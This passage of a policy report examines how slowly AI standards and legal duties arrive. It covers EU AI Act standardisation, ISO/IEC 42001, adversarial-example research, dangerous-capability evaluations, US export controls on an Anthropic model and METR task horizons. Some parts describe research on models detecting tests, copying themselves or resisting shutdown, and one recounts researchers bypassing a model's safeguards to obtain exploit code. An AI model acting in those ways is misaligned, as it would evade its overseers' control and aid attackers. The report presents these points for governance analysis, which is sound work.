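Aviation is the strongest case for setting standards slowly. Rushby thought that slow consensus worked there because new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, which leaves time to investigate accidents and put the lessons into the next edition of the standard. He also credited experienced companies and close oversight, so slow standards alone don't explain the safety record. Programming methods changed much faster than aircraft, and the parts of DO-178B about programming became outdated sooner than the rest. *Scientific Certification*, an earlier talk by Rushby, likewise argued that certification by standards works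 well in stable fields and less well for novel problems.

A committee can partly avoid choosing between speed and quality by publishing an interim text. ISO did this with SOTIF, so UN regulators could refer to the 2019 document while the committee finished the full standard.

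## The record so far of AI standards in Europe and at ISO

In most of the case histories, a standard or at least official guidance came before the legal duty. For AI, the EU set dates for the duties first, then postponed them, partly because the standards weren't ready.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act's most detailed requirements apply to providers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses the act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for these requirements.

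### Two missed deadlines and a new law

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025, which left 23 months. In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC asked how the committee could build solid standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years". By April 2025 the standards bodies were saying that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). That June the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), even though the standards bodies had already said they would need longer.

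In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and defer any comments to the next edition. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

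A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date both adopted it, but this seems to be a mistake. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the duties for the listed uses would otherwise have begun.

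Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The first harmonised standard is EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

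| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act in force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Standards request, May 2023 | EN 18286 adopted, July 2026 | About 38 months |
| Standards request, May 2023 | EN 18286 cited, October 2026 | About 41 months |
| Standards request, May 2023 | First high-risk duties, December 2027 | About 55 months |
| Proposal, April 2021 | First high-risk duties, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
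| Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for AI in products, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Thirty-eight months is fairly typical for a standard. IEC's recent average is 33 months and ISO reported 3.6 years for 2002, though those averages may start from a different event. EN 18286 was late mainly because the Commission had allowed so little time, but that is not the main reason the unfinished standards are late.

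The lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that the standards were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained time. That seems a little harsh, because the amendment also narrowed the duties. AI in a regulated product now counts as performing a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so software that only optimises the product's performance doesn't count.

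The same amendment banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, just over four months after publication, and also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines adequate safeguards, so providers have to compare theirs with the state of the art. Lawmakers can therefore impose a duty quickly if they do so without specifying its technical content.

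### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is a standard for quality management, meaning how a company organises its work so that its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

Under CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of the standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must identify the legal requirements that apply and write a strategy for meeting them. It must also assign responsibilities, make sure its staff are competent and set procedures for design, data, testing and suppliers. Once the software is on sale, the company must monitor it, control changes to it, report serious incidents and correct whatever doesn't comply. Managers must review these arrangements periodically.

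The standard leaves most of the technical content to the other harmonised standards. It requires the company to test its software, but the standards on accuracy and robustness are supposed to explain what to measure and how. An annex of the draft describes how the documents fit together. The October 2025 draft refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard for an account of the fundamental rights at stake, but that standard was still a working draft at the time.

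So a provider that follows EN 18286 today gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management and nothing else.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an audit of management leaves out

International committees finished a management standard for AI much earlier, publishing ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses, and companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet them. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025, about a year after the standard was published. No law required them to use the standard, but a certificate can help win customers.

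An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation rather than the model. If a hospital supplier has decided that its triage software should recognise 80% of urgent cases, the auditor can check that someone approved the target, that staff ran the test and that managers acted on the result. The standard sets no minimum rate, and the auditor doesn't need to run the software on new patients. Two certified companies could therefore sell products with very different error rates.

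Management standards can still help. HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents and traced most of them to specifications and later changes, which good management can improve. But a certificate is indirect evidence about a product, and that evidence is weakest where even a well-run company lacks a reliable test.

ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the AI Act partly because the two define terms such as risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include missing a sales target, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company could manage risk in the ISO sense well while paying little attention to people its software treats unfairly, although ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society.

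EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with everything the act requires of providers, which gives the auditor a firmer reference point. But it is also a management standard, and most of the technical standards it depends on don't exist yet.

### The standards still in progress

The Commission's request covers risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026 only quality management had a finished standard.

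The committee finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). National bodies received it for enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months later than planned, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In Germany, the public could comment until 11 November (DIN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft also went out on 7 May, more than eight months late, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation.

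The committee has also been rearranging its work on accuracy and robustness. The two subjects shared Part 2 of a draft "trustworthiness framework", and the Serbian standards body's listing, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), still named both in its title. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded standards programme. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the old title above a description of the new contents. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, and DIN gives that project's start date as 4 August 2026, over three years after the Commission's request.

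| Subject | Latest status | Expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited in October 2026 | None |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | Publication in January 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | Publication at the end of March 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | Approval and publication |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | In preparation | German edition of the draft in January 2027 |
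| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | Separate project since August 2026 | A draft for enquiry |
| Robustness, data quality, human oversight, conformity assessment | In development in October 2026 | Completed standards |

The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard comes out on time and the Commission is equally quick, providers will have the citation in early July 2027, five months before the first duties apply. Five months is a short time to redesign a risk process and apply it to existing products. There is also little reason to trust the forecast, given how late the draft reached enquiry.

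Three months may be optimistic for later standards too, because it is harder to check whether a robustness test is adequate than whether a company must keep certain records. The European Commission hopes to catch problems early. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the committee, and that about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. In the past, when it relied on outside consultants, it commonly found that finished standards didn't qualify for citation.

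By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and was instead pointing companies to a code of practice.

### Explanations for the delay

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has inside knowledge of the committee's work, gives the fullest account of the delay. He writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the committee is the largest anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and that they argued over working methods, governance and who could take part. Elsewhere, he also blames the standards bodies' limited resources, the tight timetable and the need for consensus among so many people. Some of the requested standards also cover areas with no existing state of the art.

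The same committee wrote the finished standard and the unfinished ones, so its size can't fully explain the difference. The novelty of each subject explains it better. For quality management, the committee could draw on ISO 9001, ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft of EN 18286 includes tables comparing it with two of them. The committee had much less to draw on for accuracy and robustness, and the accuracy standard seems to be among the furthest behind. But the draft on logging, an old subject in software, also reached enquiry more than a year late. A shortage of drafters could explain that delay, as could the committee's decision to finish quality management first.

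The scarcity of experts fits what German researchers said in interviews about unpaid standards work. To help, the EU has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards through a fellowship programme, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That averages less than €8,000 each, which covers travel and some time but wouldn't free many people from their jobs.

Borrowing standards from ISO and IEC, the first time-saving idea in the committee's slides, was of limited use. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, by Commission researchers, found that the international standards under consideration only partly covered the act's requirements. In 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). This probably slowed the work, but the Commission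 could not have cited standards that didn't fit the law.

Standards outside AI have also been delayed. Smith mentions late standards for medical devices, machinery and the security of radio equipment, and a revision of the European cement standard that has taken over ten years. Cement isn't a fast-moving technology, so its case shows that a European standard can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the pace of research.

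The October 2025 measures dealt with drafting and voting, and drafting was the larger problem. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives 22 January 2026 as the date the enquiry on EN 18286 closed, and the final vote closed on 11 June. Skipping the vote would have saved less than five months, even if revising the draft had taken no time. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were already 15 and eight months late before anyone could vote on them. Both reached enquiry within seven months of the October decision, so the drafting group may have helped. However, CEN and CENELEC didn't name the six drafts, and the committee had finished the risk management draft by December.

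### Who the experts work for

Giving the work to fewer people to speed it up makes it more important to know who they are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission who employs the committee's experts. The Commission replied that it held no documents with that information. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public has a right to know who drafts texts with legal effect.

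The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, as an EU court ruled in 2016. But it described the drafting as a private, independent and market-driven activity and said it had no power to interfere in the technical content. On 27 November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency about how the standards bodies develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

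Secrecy about employers also makes it harder to explain the delay. Simcoe could estimate how much commercial conflict slowed internet standards because the IETF's mailing lists are public and include email addresses. Nobody outside JTC 21 can make the same estimate for AI, so outsiders can't tell whether large companies slowed the drafts or supplied the experts who kept them moving.

### Adversarial examples, from 2013 to an unfinished test

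Adversarial examples are a good case for timing how long AI safety research takes to reach standards, because researchers described them clearly and the AI Act mentions them by name. In September 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues presented a method for altering inputs so that a trained program would misclassify them. That December Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a photograph, for example by labelling a school bus as an ostrich.

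Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation in 2014. Suppose a program multiplies each of an image's 150,000 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker changes each value by only 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score. The total change is

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about

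√150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

An attacker's change to an image can therefore have several hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a developer could test the program on thousands of slightly noisy photographs and find nothing wrong. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem.

Anyone can prove that an attack works by running the altered image through the network. Proving that no such image exists is much harder, and this delayed the search for a remedy. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and broke six completely and one partly. A committee that had written the best available defences into a standard in 2017 might well have required companies to install defences that didn't work.

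The committees started by describing existing methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is a technical report on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. A 2023 standard explains how to assess robustness using mathematical proof but doesn't set a level that a product must reach. Another part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods and is still a draft.

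European lawmakers were quicker to write a legal requirement. The Commission's April 2021 proposal already named adversarial examples, and Article 15 of the final act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against them where appropriate. That requirement now takes effect in December 2027.

| Event | Date | Time since December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC report on assessment methods | March 2021 | Just over 7 years |
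| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 7 years 4 months |
| ISO/IEC standard on mathematical proof | August 2023 | 9 years 8 months |
| AI Act in force | August 2024 | 10 years 7 months |
| Cybersecurity draft sent for enquiry | May 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Cybersecurity standard, as forecast | January 2027 | 13 years |
| First duties under Article 15 | December 2027 | Almost 14 years |

The cybersecurity draft requires providers to identify the attacks relevant to their system, state how much they assume an attacker knows, and test against those attacks. It also lists measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. But according to its introduction, the techniques aren't equally mature for every kind of AI. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The section on threats to generative AI, including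 large language models, is about a page long. Two providers could probably both comply while achieving quite different levels of protection, much as carmakers can under ISO 21448.

Robustness is less settled. A guide from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, offers non-binding advice until the harmonised standards are available. It refers readers to the draft of Part 2, which covered accuracy and robustness when the guide was written but now covers transparency.

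The lag from research to obligation is almost 14 years, which is longer than the median of 11 years for the earlier cases but within the rough range of 5 to 15. It is close to the lag of 14 years and 10 months for attacks on medical implants, where the research was also about deliberate attack. Counting from Biggio's paper would add only three months. But researchers had published ways to evade spam filters by 2004, and counting from then would make the lag about 23 years.

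The duty applies only to high-risk systems in the EU, and the EU has already postponed it once. If it takes effect in December 2027, providers will have to protect their systems against adversarial examples whether or not the robustness standard is finished.

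## AI requirements that bind without a finished standard

The EU has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. No technical standard existed in any of these cases, so developers mostly decided what counted as safe enough in the EU and California, and the US government decided in the June case.

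### From a 2023 proposal to an EU duty

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help someone cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) made the first systematic proposal for using such tests to decide whether to train and release a model. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

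"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine capabilities to test for. Some are useful for attacks, including hacking, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Others would help a model escape human control, such as telling whether it is being tested or copying itself to other computers. Separate "alignment evaluations" would test whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting being shut down. As a rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals itself. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

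Under the proposal, a developer first looks for warning signs in smaller models, then repeats the tests while training the large one and pauses if the results are bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors also test the model before release. Testing continues afterwards, because users find new uses for a model and updates change what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators could set a minimum time for testing before release, but noted that few outside auditors existed.

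The EU's AI Act turned much of this into law. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice explaining how providers could comply. The leaders of the safety chapter said in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute that nine months had passed since their appointment. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the duties applied from 2 August. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

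| From the May 2023 proposal to | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Just over 2 years |
| EU duties | August 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| EU enforcement against new models | August 2026 | 3 years 2 months |

All seven completed cases in the earlier comparison took longer, the shortest about five and a half years.

Part of the difference comes from the starting date. The proposal described a method that some developers had already begun to use, so the count leaves out the years researchers spent arguing that AI could become dangerous in these ways. Counting from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Shevlane and colleagues cite, would make the lag to the EU duties over seven years. The EU also had a suitable bill, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models while negotiating it. The US provisions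 on medical device security also had to wait for a suitable bill.

The researchers' involvement may also have helped, as it seems to have for papers cited in ISO standards. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of the 2023 authors, were among the chairs and vice-chairs who led work on the code's safety chapter.

### What the code requires and who signed it

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of the most powerful models. A provider must write a framework for managing systemic risk and follow it. It must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For these risks, it must run state-of-the-art evaluations, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report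 its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The code requires each provider to define and justify its own levels of risk, and doesn't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Even the organisational parts leave room for interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, 15 months after the code, analyses what this means legally and includes a detailed checklist. Companies have assigned responsibility for risk for decades, so if they need a checklist for that, they probably have a greater need for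 one on running state-of-the-art evaluations.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Because the safety chapter concerns only a few companies, Meta's absence matters more than the number of signatories. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means.

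Following the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity, because the AI Act reserves that for harmonised standards and for common specifications, which the Commission writes itself. The Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. But unlike a cited standard, the code doesn't shift the burden of proof to the authorities. Under the act, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

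There is little enforcement to judge so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and evaluation results. Until it can, regulators may struggle to tell whether a provider that reports confidently has tested its models well.

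### Company frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's law on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, went from bill to taking effect in less than a year. The AGORA database of AI laws dates the bill to 7 January 2025 in its entry *California SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

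Both laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but let each developer decide much of what it contains.

| Subject | Fixed in SB 53 | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A definition based on deaths and damage | The capabilities and test results that should cause alarm |
| Safety framework | A duty to publish and follow it | Most of the technical content |
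| Outside standards | A duty to describe the approach to them | Which ones to adopt |
| Outside assessors | A duty to describe how the developer uses them | How much they test |
| Serious incidents | A duty to report them to the state, usually within 15 days | Little |

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It also says developers' frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards, but the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. A developer could probably comply by explaining that no suitable standard exists yet, which would be true for many of these risks.

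The legal penalty for breaking one's own framework gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies test whether their models help beginners plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without a model, 10% of beginners succeed. One company's framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model raises the success rate to 30% or more, and the other's requires them at 60%. If both release models that raise the rate to 40%, and neither adds the safeguards, only the company with the stricter framework breaks the law.

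California partly guards against this by requiring a developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see when a developer weakens a promise, but the rule doesn't prevent it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a first step towards transparency and that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. There is also a good argument for leaving technical details out of the law, because it might have required something like the early defences against adversarial examples, most of which failed.

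New York's RAISE Act began with a similar problem. When Hochul signed the first version, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's, so developers will still supply most of the specifics. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and might later limit what developers can decide for themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power. This exempts small firms from the main duties, but it would also exempt a firm with a very capable model and little revenue.

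### Export controls in June 2026

The US federal government used a much faster method, an executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on 2 June, directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing.

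Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Fable had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

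Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

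If this account is right, the government withdrew a model over something people could already do with competing models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor, and officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish. Officials didn't publish the order or their reasons for it, so outsiders can't judge. A public criterion could at least have made clear what was in dispute. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a scale for such flaws. It would score how much a flaw lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

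The government could act within days because it probably used an existing law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Commerce Department has often used that law to send private letters to chip companies, though never so broadly. OSHA relied on a similarly broad duty after the shop worker's death. A broad power nearly eliminates the delay, but it does so by letting whoever uses it decide what to require.

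### Voluntary testing or a licence

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner's analysis argues that a programme can't be voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

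The Federation of American Scientists has nearly the opposite worry, that companies can ignore the framework without legal penalty. Both worries can be right, because a company that declines to take part breaks no rule but may still face consequences. Executives told The Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns (Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). This kind of pressure works best on companies that have something to lose and expect the government to notice them.

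According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finished the framework in early August but hadn't published it by mid-October. Ramkumar's sources said that it exempts US models that anyone can download, and that companies and officials might disagree about which closed models have state-of-the-art hacking abilities. In July, the Congressional Research Service had already warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short.

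Critics mostly accept that some review is justified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls testing before release reasonable in principle, and Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. They object to unlimited discretion. De Mooy wants the government to report the outcomes of reviews and to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access and how a developer can appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside knew how the government had chosen them.

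A government can publish its thresholds while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy points out that the US government long published the strength of encryption at which export controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because a model's ability to hack is hard to measure, unlike the length of an encryption key. Developers might also train a model to score just below a published threshold. But publishing a general description of the abilities that lead to a review, with a deadline for the decision, would reveal little and let companies plan.

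Speed matters a lot if a dangerous model is already in public use, and no standards committee could have answered a reported flaw in three days. But much of the harm from this decision fell on ordinary users and businesses, who lost a tool without warning and couldn't know when it would return. De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. If the reports are true, outside researchers lost one of the few ways to check the government's judgements.

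### Zero drafts, common specifications and insurance

Officials and companies can also write technical content faster than the ordinary standards process allows. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects comments, writes a first text and passes it to a standards body. Its first subjects included documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. UL 4600 had a similar head start. A zero draft can save the time a committee would spend writing a first version, but the committee still has to agree on the text.

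Common specifications could give the EU binding technical content without a committee of national bodies. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the Commission may write them if it has requested a standard, the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected soon. A provider that follows them is presumed to conform. In 2025 the Commission said it was ready to step in if the standards for high-risk AI were late, but when they were, it proposed postponing the duties. Commission staff writing the specifications would also have lacked established tests for accuracy and robustness.

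The Commission can't easily use this power for general-purpose models, because it first has to request a standard, and by October 2026 it hadn't. The lack of a request therefore delays both ways of getting a presumption of conformity.

Insurers could make a standard binding without any new law, by refusing to cover companies that don't meet it or charging them more. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Specialist bodies would write detailed standards and accredit auditors, and insurers would use the audits to decide whom to cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a stake in the idea, but the report's many other contributors include people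 from universities, AI companies and established insurers.

Insurers needn't wait for years of claims before pricing AI risk. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide, and want insurers to set prices partly by how a system performs in tests. That would give a company a financial reason to improve its results before each policy renewal, even if the law doesn't change. But insurers can't yet demand much. Most of their exposure to AI agents is unpriced, in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, and some insurers are responding by excluding AI altogether. In surveys that the report cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

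Insurance also works less well for the disasters Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an AI system causes $100 billion in damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little financial reason to demand tests that would prevent the rest. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one flaw in a provider's model could produce claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate, but that catastrophes affecting whole societies will need special institutions and possibly government backing.

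## Forecasting how far AI capability moves during the delay

The content of a requirement dates from some time before the requirement applies, whoever writes it. The capability gap is the growth in AI capability between those two dates. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a more ambitious gap, between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. Comparing AI only with its own past is easier, and two well-known scales exist for this.

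### The length of task an AI agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

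GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

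METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Its revised analysis (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, over the whole record since 2019, but only 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later fit of 129 days for the same recent period, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The calculations below use seven months for the long-run trend and a rounded four months for the recent one.

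METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

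### The Epoch Capabilities Index

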